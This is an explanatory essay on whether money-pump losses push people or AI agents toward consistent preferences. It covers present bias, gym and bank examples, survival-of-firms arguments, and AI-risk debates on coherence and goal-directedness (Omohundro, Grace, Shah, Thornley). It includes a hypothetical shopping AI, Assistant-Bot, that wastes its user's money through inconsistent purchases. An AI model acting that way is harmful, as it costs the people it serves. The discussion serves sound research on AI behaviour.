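# Does Market Pressure Make People, or AI Agents, More Consistent?

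## How inconsistent choices can cost money

Economists and philosophers call a person consistent when the person's choices and plans fit together, so that one choice does not undo another at a cost. Writers on artificial intelligence usually call this coherence. Economists long assumed that people are consistent. In their standard model, people maximise a single utility function (a numerical scale of how much they want each outcome) and rank their future plans the same way whenever they are asked. *Psychology and Economics* (DellaVigna, 2009) sets out this model and then surveys the evidence against it. Real people depart from the model in regular ways that cost them money. For example, they pay for gym visits they never make, or choose a bank account without considering its overdraft fee.

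Some writers on AI expect such losses to gradually reduce inconsistency, since an agent that keeps losing money has a reason to change. But somebody else usually receives that money, and economists who study firms have found reasons to expect the opposite, because a business that profits from its customers' mistakes has little reason to correct them.

### The money pump

Suppose an agent holds item A and prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It would pay a little more than $1 to swap any item for one it prefers. A dealer offers C in exchange for A and $1, then B for C and another $1, then A for B and a third dollar. The agent accepts each offer because it prefers the new item to the one it has. It now holds A again but has $3 less, and the dealer can start another round. A money pump is a series of trades like this, each acceptable to the agent, that returns it to its starting point with less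 money.

Preferences that each seem sensible can still lose a person money if together they form a circle. *Money-Pump Arguments*, a book on the philosophy of rational choice, opens with a candidate for a university post and a corrupt dean. The dean can offer a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 or an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers the higher title when it costs only $500 in salary, but prefers the money when the gap is $1,000. The candidate therefore prefers the full professorship to the associate, the associate to the assistant, and the assistant to the full. The candidate pays the dean a $20 bribe for each change of contract, and after three changes is back at the original offer and $60 poorer.

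An agent that knows the whole series of offers in advance can avoid the full loss in this version. If a refusal ends the trading, the agent can see that it would accept the third swap, so accepting the second would leave it with A and $3 less, while refusing would leave it with C and only $1 less. It already prefers C to A, so it stops after one trade, having paid $1 for something it likes better than what it started with.

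*Money-Pump Arguments* accepts this objection and changes the scheme so that foresight leads the agent to pay. For example, suppose the agent has A and the dealer offers to go away for $1. If the agent refuses, the dealer will offer B in exchange for A at no charge, and if the agent refuses that too, C in exchange for A. The agent reasons backwards from the last offer, which it would accept because it prefers C to A. Refusing the second offer would therefore leave it with C, and it prefers B to C, so it would accept B. This means that refusing the first offer would leave it with B. Because it prefers A to B by more than a dollar, it pays the $1, even though it could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

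*Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) argues that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser, even with this scheme, because such a person adopts a plan and keeps to it whatever looks better along the way. The chapter denies, though, that rationality requires anyone to be so resolute. Levy observes in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* that the long-standing objections to the money pump likewise show how an agent can avoid the threat of exploitation without removing the irrationality. This is a problem for philosophers who use the money pump to argue about what rationality demands, but it also shows that inconsistent preferences don't always lead to losses in a market. A person with circular preferences loses nothing until a dealer who knows the circle can make the right offers in the right order.

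### Present bias

Few customers cycle among three contracts. A more common inconsistency is between a person's plans and their later choices. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, ask the reader to imagine choosing between seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. On February 1, almost everyone would choose the seven hours, but on the morning of April 1, most people would put the work off and do eight. O'Donoghue and Rabin named this tendency present-biased preferences. When people weigh two future moments against each other, they give more weight to the earlier one as it gets closer.

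Economists usually write this with two numbers, beta and delta. If *u* is how good or bad each period is in itself, the value of a whole course of events, seen from period *t*, is

U<sub>t</sub> = u<sub>t</sub> + βδu<sub>t+1</sub> + βδ²u<sub>t+2</sub> + βδ³u<sub>t+3</sub> + …

Delta represents ordinary patience and shrinks a payoff by the same proportion for each further period of delay. Beta, which is at most 1, further discounts every payoff that isn't immediate. When beta is 1, the formula reduces to the standard model. In the unpleasant work example, if delta is 1, a person choosing on February 1 prefers seven hours to eight, because both jobs lie in the future and beta multiplies them equally. On April 1, the seven hours count in full but the eight count as 8β, so anyone whose beta is below 7/8 postpones.

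The formula fits an old laboratory finding by Richard Thaler, which DellaVigna reports. The median subject was indifferent between $15 now and $20 in a month, and also between $15 now and $100 in ten years. The first answer implies an annual discount rate of 345 percent, and the second implies 19 percent. The choices were hypothetical, which weakens the evidence somewhat, but DellaVigna thinks the pattern recurs across enough experiments to be real.

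Present bias can cost people money by reversing their preferences. Suppose a gym visit takes effort valued at −6 on the day and brings a health benefit valued at 10 later, with beta at 0.5 and delta at 1. The day before, both the effort and the benefit lie in the future, so going is worth 0.5 × (10 − 6) = 2. On the day itself, the effort is immediate and beta reduces only the benefit, so going is worth 0.5 × 10 − 6 = −1, and the person who planned to go now prefers not to.

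How much a change of heart costs depends on whether the consumer expects it. A naive consumer, who does not, will pay 1.5 for gym access the day before because a visit then seems worth 2, but will stay at home on the day. A sophisticated consumer has the same preferences but predicts that the visit will be worth −1 on the day, so they decline access alone. They would pay 1.5 for the same access if it came with a fine of 2 for not turning up. On the day, going would be worth −1 and staying at home −2, so they would go and avoid the fine. Economists call such an arrangement a commitment device.

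A partially naive person falls between these extremes, expecting some present bias but too little of it. In the gym example, the buyer expects to go if they predict their own beta will be 0.6 or more. Their true beta is 0.5, so overestimating it by as little as 0.1 is enough to cause the whole loss.

Measured errors can be much larger. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) ran an experiment with 1,248 members of a fitness facility in the American Midwest. They compared how often members expected to attend, how often they did attend, and what they would pay for incentives to attend more. They estimated an actual beta of 0.55, a beta of 0.84 in the members' own forecasts, and a long-run benefit of $9.66 a visit. With these estimates and a delta of 1, the formula implies that the average member wants in advance to make every visit whose effort costs less than $9.66,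 expects to make those that cost less than about $8.11, and actually makes those that cost less than about $5.31. People pay for the visits between $5.31 and $8.11 and then skip them, a pattern that DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier had already found in real gym contracts.

Sophistication is harder to spot than the theory suggests. A natural test is whether people ask for commitment, and many of these gym members did. Offered a choice between $80 outright and $80 only if they made at least 12 visits in four weeks, 49 percent chose the conditional payment. But 27 to 34 percent also accepted contracts that paid only if they went less often than some threshold, and about half of those who signed up for more exercise also signed up for less, which no plan for self-control explains. When the experimenters made members more aware of their own overoptimism, demand for the contracts to attend more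 fell. Carrera and colleagues conclude that noisy judgement of an unfamiliar offer accounts for part of the demand. They estimate that the average person who took a contract to attend more lost between about $8 and $19, depending on the threshold.

Foresight does not always help either. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that it protects people when the unpleasant part comes first, as with exercise, but can hurt them when the reward comes first. Suppose a voucher buys one meal, worth 4 on Monday, 7 on Tuesday or 12 on Wednesday, and its holder values any later meal at half its worth (a beta of 0.5). A naive holder waits on Monday, expecting to hold out for the 12, but on Tuesday prefers 7 now to half of 12 and uses the voucher. A sophisticated holder predicts on Monday that this will happen, prefers 4 now to half of 7, and uses the voucher at once, ending up with 3 less than the naive holder. Sophisticated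 people are therefore still inconsistent, and foresight only sometimes makes up for it.

### Three faults that look alike from the till

The naive gym-goer's preferences conflict, because they rank going to the gym and staying home differently the evening before than they do on the day. They also mispredict their own behaviour. Discussions of consumer mistakes often group these two problems with a third, inattention to prices, which can occur without either of them.

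Conflicting preferences alone do not cause a person to lose money to someone else. The sophisticated customer who declines the gym's offer has conflicting preferences but pays nothing. That customer still misses a visit worth 10 − 6 = 4 when judged in advance, but no one else gains that value.

People can wrongly predict their own behavior even when their preferences stay the same. *Behavioral Industrial Organization* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2018), a survey of how firms deal with customers who make mistakes, cites Michael Grubb's model of mobile-phone plans. In this model, customers want the same things before and after signing, but they underestimate how much their calling will vary. Providers respond with plans in which the price of each extra minute rises as customers use more minutes.

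People can also lose money through inattention. Heidhues and Kőszegi use an example from Mark Armstrong and John Vickers, in which people choose a bank account as if overdraft charges did not exist. Suppose one account costs $5 a month with no overdraft charge, and another is free but will charge a particular customer $20 in a typical month. A customer who looks only at the monthly fee takes the free account and pays the bank $15 a month more than necessary. Heidhues and Kőszegi call this kind of charge an additional price, which naive buyers ignore when they choose and pay afterwards. "Naive" here covers anyone who fails to foresee a charge they will pay, as well as people who misjudge their own self-control. The customer loses this money even though their preferences may be perfectly coherent. They prefer more money to less, today and next month, and the dean with his three contracts could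 not profit from them.

One way to tell the faults apart is to see whether accurate information corrects them. A bank customer who sees the full yearly cost of both accounts will switch. A gym-goer who sees their attendance record should forecast better, and this is roughly what happened in the Midwest. Carrera and colleagues gave some members their past attendance and told them that people at this gym tend to overestimate how often they will go. The beta in members' forecasts fell from 0.86 to 0.78, still well above the actual 0.55. But no information reduces the weight people give to the effort when the day comes.

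So losing money and being inconsistent are separate conditions. Exploitation here means earning more from a person because of that person's mistake or inconsistency, whether or not it is legal. A customer who learns to check overdraft fees becomes harder to exploit, but that hardly makes the customer more consistent.

### Who gains, and does the loser change?

Whether market pressure makes people more consistent depends partly on who gains the money they lose, because whoever gains it benefits if the mistake continues. In the money pump, the dealer gains. With the gym it is less obvious, because a gym that earns well from absent members may cut its advertised price to attract more of them, and the members who do attend then pay less. Heidhues and Kőszegi report that competition often moves money in this way from naive customers to sophisticated ones.

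The other question is whether losing money changes how the loser behaves. Nothing in the dean's story shows that the candidate acts differently the next day. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) argues more generally that a trait that leaves an agent open to manipulation does not disappear for that reason alone. The loss has to lead to a change in the trait, through the agent's own efforts, the process that produced the agent, or selection among agents. According to DellaVigna, people in markets adjust their habits to the incentives they face and drift towards settings that suit them, but firms often profit by accentuating a weakness, and people make decisions such as buying a house too rarely to learn much from them.

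Arguments about AI draw on human behaviour because people are the best-documented case of intelligent agents losing money through inconsistency. Grace (2021) examines the claim that the same sort of loss will tend to make advanced AI goal-directed, meaning it will act across many situations to make certain outcomes more likely. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, lists that claim among the reasons people give for expecting dangerous systems. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, proposed the opposite, that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. His main example is human beings, who are apparently the cleverest creatures on the planet and yet often self-defeating. He also surveyed experts for their impressions, and they judged smarter entities to be less coherent, according to a summary by Anthropic, the developer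 of the Claude models. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the errors of AI models directly. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that their measure, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, would rate a rock as extremely coherent. The human record avoids that problem because it consists of actual choices with prices attached. It is a limited guide to AI, however, because a developer can retrain a model that keeps losing money, and no one can retrain a person in that way.

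## The view that losses push agents towards consistency

Some economists expect a market to produce sensible behaviour among firms even if nobody in it learns anything. Their argument requires only that firms which keep losing money eventually close.

### Firms that stay in business

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) argued that firms cannot pick the most profitable action, as they do in the standard model, when they cannot foresee the results of their actions. Each action has a range of possible results, and if one has a higher average but a wider spread than another, neither is the maximum. Alchian therefore asked which firms survive, whatever their owners were thinking, and answered that firms that make a profit survive and those that make losses disappear.

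He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, when only one road has any petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving. They were lucky, though an observer might call them far-sighted. An economist who knows where the petrol is can predict the traffic without knowing how anyone chose a route. Similarly, suppose wages rise and every employer says in a survey that he has not changed his workforce. The firms that already used less labour for each unit of capital now have lower costs than their rivals, so more of them survive, and the average firm ends up using less labour even though no single firm has changed.

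Milton Friedman took a similar argument further in 1953. He claimed that businesses whose habits happen to match what a rational maximiser would do will prosper and expand, while others will lose resources. He concluded that economists may treat firms as if they maximised their returns. Friedman compared this to predicting an expert billiard player's shots by assuming that the player knows the geometry. The player probably doesn't, but would not be an expert if their shots differed much from those the geometry recommends.

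Alchian's conclusion was weaker. A firm needs only to do better than its actual competitors, just as, he wrote, the fastest runner wins a race even if all the runners loaf. If every firm in a market makes the same mistake, the mistake drives none of them out. He also warned against treating survival as evidence of skill, and borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. If two million Parisians paired off and tossed coins once a second, eight hours a day, with each pair stopping when its players were level again, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, count Alchian as a forerunner of behavioural economics because he denied that firms can operate as rational maximisers. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, survey later work on which firms and investors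 survive.

The argument applies less well to customers. Friedman acknowledged that a losing business can survive if it receives resources from outside, and most households are in roughly that position. A customer who wastes $15 a month on the wrong bank account still receives a salary every month, and so remains a customer.

Agents can also learn from losses. Alchian expected firms to copy whatever their successful rivals had in common, and to experiment. But he doubted that trial and error would lead them to the best choice. That would require a firm to be able to tell whether a trial succeeded, and every step to be an improvement. A short-sighted grasshopper on a heap of rocks can climb to the top of its own rock, but it may have to go down first to reach the top of the heap. The economist Sidney Winter objected that firms cannot learn a profitable practice from a rival that never consciously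 adopted it.

### Machines that repair themselves

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro thought that advanced AI would correct its weaknesses without waiting for rivals to exploit them. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a talk from March 2008, he accepted that other agents push each of us towards rational behaviour, because they have an incentive to look for our irrationalities and profit from them. Natural selection does something similar among competing species. He said that both processes act only on weaknesses that a competitor is currently exploiting. He thought a machine that could examine and rewrite itself would look for all its weaknesses, including those nobody had noticed, and remove them "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". At the limit it would maximise expected utility, which means giving each outcome a value, weighting each value by the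 probability that an action leads to that outcome, and taking the action with the highest total.

Omohundro (2008), the paper behind the talk, cites people as a partial precedent. They have little access to their own mental machinery, yet they try to improve it with cognitive behavioural therapy, hypnosis, drugs and exercise. Software that could read its own code would have much better tools, though Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues against the view that it would want to use them. Omohundro also expected such systems to deliberate carefully before changing themselves, because a modification that subtly altered a system's goals would be a disaster by its present goals. This might slow the removal of inconsistencies in particular, because removing one requires a system to change its preferences in some way.

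Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, argued for coherence with his own money pump. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, he imagines having circular preferences among three pizza toppings and losing a penny by trading slices until he is back to the one he started with. He calls this a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy (here, keeping the original slice and the penny) does strictly better.

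In Yudkowsky's argument, circular preferences can cause losses even if no dealer designs a series of offers around them, provided that all the options stay available. The version on Arbital, a reference site, borrows another example from Omohundro, in which somebody has circular preferences among Berkeley, San Francisco and San Jose and wastes a lot of time on taxi rides. A taxi driver can earn the fares without knowing about the circle, and nobody gains the time the passenger loses. The argument does not determine how to repair the preferences, though, because any of the six possible strict rankings of three toppings would stop the loss.

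Omohundro's talk went beyond these examples and presented a theorem that an agent must behave as if it maximised expected utility or else be open to exploitation. The philosopher Elliott Thornley denies that any such theorem exists. In *There are no coherence theorems*, he rejects the first premise of the usual argument, which is that there are theorems showing that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. The second premise is that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies, and the conclusion is that these agents will be coherent.

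His counterexample is an agent with incomplete preferences, which has some pairs of options that it neither ranks nor considers equally good. Suppose an agent holds a voucher for a week in Rome. It prefers a week to five days, but it has no preference between a bicycle and either trip. This can't be a tie, because if the bicycle were as good as both trips, the two trips would be equally good. The agent might swap the week for the bicycle and then the bicycle for the five days, and end up with something worse than it had. Thornley's remedy is a rule that the agent never takes an option worse than one it has already turned down. Having given up the week, the agent refuses the five days and keeps the bicycle, so it avoids the loss without forming a complete ranking.

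The rule works only if the agent remembers what it has refused. After the first swap, the rule also makes the agent act as though it had ranked the bicycle above the shorter trip. Still, if such a simple rule can prevent the loss, then losses give the agent no reason to complete its preferences.

### Three routes from a loss to a change

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, identifies three routes by which losses could make agents more coherent. The agent itself may have a reason to reform its preferences. The agent's designer, or a selection procedure that rewards success, may make it more coherent. Or coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones. In each case, people and machines can respond to the incentive without knowing the philosophical argument.

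Her main example is Assistant-Bot, an imagined AI that shops for its user. It offers to buy a gym membership at $5 a week, then agrees to a $7 upgrade that adds morning classes. Next, it accepts a discount of $1 a week for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week instead of $5 but cannot go to the morning classes, which were the only reason to pay more.

Assistant-Bot prefers a membership to none, a better membership to a worse one, and more money to less. These preferences are each reasonable, but Assistant-Bot weighs them differently in different comparisons. Paying for the upgrade implies that the morning classes are worth at least $2 a week to it, and giving them up for the discount implies that they are worth at most $1. Because it prefers more money to less, it has a reason to change a policy that gives money away for nothing. Settling on one value for the classes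 will change what it buys. If the value is high, it will keep the $7 membership, and if the value is low, it will never upgrade.

The second route is through the bot's user and makers, who also prefer money to nothing and so have much the same incentive to alter the bot if they can. Grace gives a case in which an owner has this incentive even though the AI is perfectly coherent. The AI values red balls more on Tuesdays than on other days. Its owner refuses to pay $13 for one, and the AI then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday. Together they could have done better. AI Impacts notes that in such cases it is less clear that coherence matters as a separate motive, because the owner mainly wants an AI that shares the owner's preferences, whereas a gym that supplied Assistant-Bot to its customers would want something different.

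On the third route, an assistant that wastes a dollar a week would lose users to one that does not, much as Alchian's high-cost firms lose to cheaper rivals. Grace works through only the first route in detail. She expects the other two to be similar but says she hasn't thought them through. This leaves a gap, because a commercial AI system depends on its developers and customers at least as much as on any ability to revise itself.

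Self-reform also has demanding conditions, of which AI Impacts lists four. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, which is hard if it lies in the relationship between many preferences. The likely loss must be large enough to make the problem a priority. The agent must be able to alter its own preferences. Finally, it must treat the loss as a reason to change, which it may not do, because it made each trade willingly. Suppose it values an apple at $1 in one comparison and $2 in another, and takes both equally seriously. Then by its own standards $1 is worth as much as $2, and it has no clear reason to mind losing a dollar. Grace concedes that a genuinely incoherent creature may have no reason to reform by its own standards, but she guesses that in practice such creatures often want to.

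### Whether coherence rules anything out

Grace was replying to the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who had objected in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* that coherence arguments predict nothing on their own, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a robot that lies on the ground and twitches perfectly maximises a utility function that gives 1 to any history in which the robot does exactly what it in fact does, and 0 to every other history. Grace illustrates the same point with a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveller is back at the starting point with less money, but this is not a money pump, because the traveller wanted to spend some time in Paris.

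Grace makes two replies. The first is that Shah's point is about what is logically possible, but a forecast needs probabilities, and coherence can make some kinds of behaviour much more likely without ruling any out. The second is that a creature that looks coherent from outside may still change. If the twitching creature has preferences that its twitching doesn't serve, and it can notice and correct this, it will change, even though an observer could have invented a utility function that fits the twitching. She compares two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy to sit there. The other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. Neither car is moving, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settles the argument.

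Researchers can often distinguish what human customers prefer from what they do. For example, the gym members whom Carrera and colleagues studied had forecast more visits than they made, which suggests that they did not simply want to pay and stay at home. It is much less clear what would count as a preference inside an AI system. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, raised this problem in a comment on Grace's post. Her reply to Shah depends on internal preferences that are distinct from behaviour, but in a footnote she suggests that a preference is something that tends to produce actions favouring certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. Ngo objects that this defines preferences by behaviour again, so Shah's criticism still applies.

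Ngo compared expected utility to the health points in a video game. Within the game, one could prove theorems about health points, such as that having more is always better. Real people also die if they take enough damage, but that does not mean they have health points. Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, replied that a proof that doctors should sort patients by something like health points would be a great advance in medicine. Ngo agreed that it might help doctors set priorities, but thought it would mislead anyone trying to build an artificial liver. He said he did not know what it meant for a real agent to become an expected utility maximiser, and didn't think anyone else knew either, but he did not claim that Grace's conclusion was false.

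Shah and Grace agreed more than their titles suggest. In the same comments, Shah accepted that the argument works for an agent that already cares about fairly simple things. He had been objecting to people who infer goals from intelligence alone. Grace replied that she had only meant to argue for the step from weak goals to strong ones. Shah agreed that this version makes sense, though neither knew how strong the effect would be. Rob Bensinger, another commenter, suggested that Shah replace "imply" in his title with "entail", since in ordinary speech "imply" can mean "make likely". The AI Alignment Forum's *Coherence Arguments* page now lists Shah's post with "entail" in the title.

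### From coherence to goals

If an agent that twitches on the ground can be coherent, then an agent could in principle become more coherent without becoming more purposeful. Grace thinks this would be rare, but she offers her reasons as initially plausible hypotheses, not results.

She expects reform to leave an agent with preferences close to its original ones. Suppose a creature will exchange red balls for blue ones at any rate between ten and fifteen blue balls per red. It might give fifteen blue balls for a red one, then trade the red one back for ten, losing five blue balls each time. The obvious fix is to settle on one rate in between, such as twelve. The creature could also become coherent by coming to want one exact sequence of purchases, or by losing interest in balls and wanting to ride a dolphin instead, but few processes of reform would have either result. AI systems with anything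 like preferences will probably start out caring about ordinary things such as money, points or clicks, and reform would make them shrewder at pursuing those same things.

Grace also argues that incoherence wastes effort. Two people who keep taking the wheel from each other to drive to different places will not get as far in any direction as one of them would alone. A company that has three chief executives in a row with different priorities puts much of its effort into starting and cancelling projects, even if none of them tries to undermine the others. An agent that stops working against itself gets further with whatever goals it still has. Together, the two points suggest that a typical reformed agent wants roughly what it wanted before and gets more of it.

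The argument depends mostly on the first of these hypotheses. Grace grants that this hypothesis depends on how the agent works, since where an agent ends up depends on what its "preferences" consist of and how it detects and resolves conflicts between them. The pressure also doesn't remove every oddity. A creature that values a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on every other day is still coherent, so it faces no obvious pressure from within to change.

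### What reform costs

Grace says that humans are an awkward case for this view, because hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, and more recently of culture, have not made them coherent. Her example is the Allais paradox. In a standard version, people first choose between a certain $1 million and a gamble with an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Many take the certain million. They then choose between an 11 percent chance of $1 million and a 10 percent chance of $5 million, and many of the same people take the 10 percent chance of $5 million.

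No utility function allows both choices. Let *u*(1) and *u*(5) be the utilities of $1 million and $5 million, and let nothing be worth 0. Preferring the certain million means that

u(1) > 0.89u(1) + 0.10u(5), and so 0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5).

Preferring the 10 percent chance of $5 million in the second pair means that 0.10u(5) > 0.11u(1), which is the reverse.

Grace does not think the human record settles what will happen with AI. Well-designed computers have quickly done things that took people hundreds of thousands of years, and the strength of the pressure depends on how hard it is to reform, which depends on the machinery available for it. Other forces may also have pushed people towards inconsistency, since hypocrisy, for example, can benefit a social animal.

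An agent can also stop a loss without becoming more coherent. One commenter on Grace's post said that a creature might adopt a simple fix for the particular money pump it keeps meeting, which would reduce the pressure to become more consistent. For example, Assistant-Bot could adopt a rule against accepting more than one offer from the same gym. The rule would save the user's dollar, but Assistant-Bot would still misjudge the next pair of choices, perhaps at a phone shop. Thornley's rule is a more general fix of the same kind.

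Whether anyone does more than patch a mistake depends on how much money is at stake. Assistant-Bot's mistake costs its user $52 a year, which hardly justifies overhauling all its preferences. If a million users ran identical copies, the same mistake would cost them $52 million a year, and a developer could correct every copy with one round of retraining. Pressure through an agent's makers might therefore be strong where self-reform is weak, but only if the makers learn of the loss and have some reason to care about it. The third route depends on how quickly a wasteful agent loses ground to its rivals, and on whether those rivals are any better. AI Impacts acknowledges that the pressure towards coherence may be so weak that it is often irrelevant. The arguments don't include estimates of the losses or of the resources reform would require, and both could be very different for a household,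 a firm and a trained model.

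## The view that competition protects inconsistent people

Some economists argue that many inconsistent consumers lose nothing, because competing sellers can't charge a confused customer more than anyone else. In *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, Laibson (2018) gives the example of a person who thinks eating an apple will save their life and would pay $10 million for one. The mistake costs them nothing, because shops sell apples to everyone at the same price. If the person thought only one farm's apples would work, and the farmer knew it, the farmer could charge the full $10 million.

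### A round trip at common prices

Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, turned this idea into a theorem. In a competitive equilibrium, all markets clear and everyone does the best they can by their own judgment. Laibson and Yariv proved that no consumer in such an equilibrium makes a series of trades that leaves them with strictly less than they started with. The theorem allows consumers to hold any beliefs about their own future behaviour, including false ones.

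Laibson illustrates it with a naive consumer who has 3 units of consumption for the first day, 2 for the second and 1 for the third. Each day's utility is the logarithm of that day's consumption, and beta is 0.5. On the first day, the consumer weights the second and third days equally, so they want to consume the same amount on both. But on the second day, they give the third day only half weight, so they want to consume twice as much on the second day as on the third.

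| Consumption on days 1, 2 and 3 | One dealer | Competing dealers |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After the first trade | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After the second trade | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

A dealer without rivals first sells the consumer an even split of the last two days, charging the most the consumer will pay. The next day, the dealer sells back an uneven split, again charging the most the consumer will pay. The consumer ends up with less on every day, and the dealer keeps about a third of a unit. If dealers compete, they undercut each other until one unit on any day trades for one unit on any other. The consumer then swaps half a unit from the second day to the third, changes their mind, and swaps it back at the same price.

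A sophisticated consumer with the same preferences is safe even from the single dealer. They know on the first day which trade they will accept on the second, and in Laibson's example the dealer's best offer is the 3, 2 and 1 they already have.

Selden and Wei (2015) list the theorem's assumptions in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*. Consumers know current and future prices, and those prices stay fixed. More consumption is always better, though each extra unit adds less. Preferences are time separable, so the value of one day's consumption doesn't depend on consumption on other days.

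Laibson and Yariv constructed a case in which the theorem fails without this last assumption. On the first day, a person cares only about consumption on the third. On the second day, the same person maximises

ln(c<sub>1</sub> + αc<sub>2</sub> + c<sub>3</sub>) + c<sub>2</sub>.

Suppose that α is 0.5 and every price is 1. If the person reaches the second day with 0.8 units, they consume 0.6 and leave 0.2 for the third. If they reach it with only 0.5, they consume nothing and leave all of it for the third. A sophisticated person with 0.8 units would therefore throw away 0.3 on the first day. Consuming the 0.3 that day instead would not help, because c<sub>1</sub> appears in the second day's formula and would make the person spend everything on the second day. With time-separable preferences, they could consume whatever they were tempted to throw away.

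Economists have used money pumps to dismiss unusual preferences, arguing either that people with such preferences would go bankrupt or that the preferences must be rare because such self-defeating trades are rare. The theorem weakens both arguments. It may also be hard to tell from purchases who is inconsistent. Selden and Wei show that when utility is logarithmic, a present-biased person buys exactly what some perfectly consistent person would buy. In Laibson's example, the consistent person gives the three days weights of 1, 2/3 and 1/3, and both people would divide 6 units into 3, 2 and 1.

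The consumer's round trip is free only if trading is free. Yariv and Laibson (2004), in *Safety in Markets*, an earlier version of the paper, found that with transaction costs, trades that are certain to lose money become plausible, but only for people who misjudge their own future behaviour. Suppose each swap in the three-day example costs 0.01 units. The naive consumer swaps twice and loses 0.02, while the sophisticated consumer foresees the second swap and makes neither. Any pressure from these losses therefore acts on people's forecasts, not their preferences.

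### Keeping the money but losing the plan

According to the theorem, competition protects what people own, but trade can still leave them worse off. Suppose Laibson's consumer starts instead with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units. Competitive trading again leads to 3, 2 and 1. The total is still 6, so nobody has taken anything. But on both the first and second days the consumer would have preferred the original amounts, and on the third day they have 1 unit instead of 1.5. This also happens to sophisticated consumers, who know that they will move consumption from the third day to the second when the time comes, so they take more on the first.

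A market could in principle solve this by selling commitment contracts. Laibson thinks this would work only for sophisticated buyers, and only if no third party offered to undo the contract later. The contract would also have to allow for unforeseen events and would be risky for anyone likely to make a mistake when signing it.

*Deception and Consumer Protection in Competitive Markets*, by Heidhues, Köszegi and Murooka, describes a model in which competing lenders offer commitment to some borrowers and the opposite to others. A borrower takes a loan and later repays it in two instalments. When signing, the borrower gives both instalments equal weight, but when the first falls due, they multiply the weight of the second by beta. Suppose an instalment of *x* causes pain of *x*²/2 and beta is 0.5. A sophisticated borrower takes a loan of 2 with two fixed instalments of 1, so they can't put off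 repayment. The contract is worth 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1 to them.

A borrower who overestimates their own beta gets a loan of 3 and a choice between repaying 1.73 straight away and repaying 1 straight away and 2 later. They sign because they expect to take the first option, which looks very cheap. When the time comes, the two options feel equally painful, so the lender only needs to make the second slightly more attractive. The borrower takes it and repays exactly the 3 borrowed. The lender makes no profit, but by the borrower's own standards at signing, the contract was worth 3 − 0.5 − 2 = 0.5, half as much as the sophisticated borrower's.

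This loss would not show up in the borrower's bank balance, which makes it hard to learn from. Partial learning wouldn't help. A borrower who expects a beta of 0.51 gets the same contract as one who expects 0.9, since both wrongly predict that they will take the first option.

McQuillin and Sugden (2012), in *How the market responds to dynamically inconsistent preferences*, defend competitive markets by a different standard, arguing that they are efficient at giving people opportunities to get what they want, even if those wants are incoherent. By this standard, a person who changes their mind twice and can act on it both times might count as well served, even though their first plan failed.

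### When buyers overlook a price

The consumers in Laibson and Yariv's model misjudge themselves but know all the prices. Heidhues and Kőszegi examine what competition does when buyers overlook a price, using a model that generalises earlier work by Xavier Gabaix and Laibson.

Two firms stand at opposite ends of a street one unit long, and customers are spread evenly along it. Supplying a customer costs a firm *c*, and travelling to a firm costs the customer *t* per unit of distance. Distance can also represent differences in taste, and a higher *t* gives each firm more market power. Each firm sets a visible price *f* and an additional price *a*, up to a<sub>max</sub>, that customers overlook.

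Because the additional price drives nobody away, both firms set it to a<sub>max</sub>. Each customer then brings in a profit of f + a<sub>max</sub> − c. If one firm raises *f* by a small amount ε, it earns ε more from its half of the street, but loses ε/2t customers to its rival. The gain and the loss balance when

1/2 = (f + a<sub>max</sub> − c)/2t, and so f = c + t − a<sub>max</sub>.

Customers therefore pay *c* + *t* in total, however large the hidden charge is. They would pay the same total if they understood both prices, because firms would then compete on the total. Firms make a profit of *t* per customer either way. Economists call this result "safety in markets". Heidhues and colleagues explain that customers who will pay an unexpected charge are valuable, so firms compete hard to attract them and end up giving away the hidden revenue. They add that officials who enforce competition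 law often use similar reasoning to argue that competition policy is the best consumer protection.

For example, suppose a bank account costs $50 to provide and customers value it at $100. They will all also pay a $50 overdraft fee that they don't foresee and that costs the bank nothing. A monopolist charges $100 for the account, the most customers will knowingly pay, and collects $150 from each customer including the fee. If many identical banks compete, *t* is close to zero and the visible price falls to 50 + 0 − 50 = $0. The fee covers the cost of the account, and naive customers pay $50 in total, as informed customers would.

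Competition saves the naive customers $100 here, but it saves informed customers, who would have paid the monopolist $100 in total, only $50. Heidhues and Kőszegi conclude that naivety strengthens the case for competition policy.

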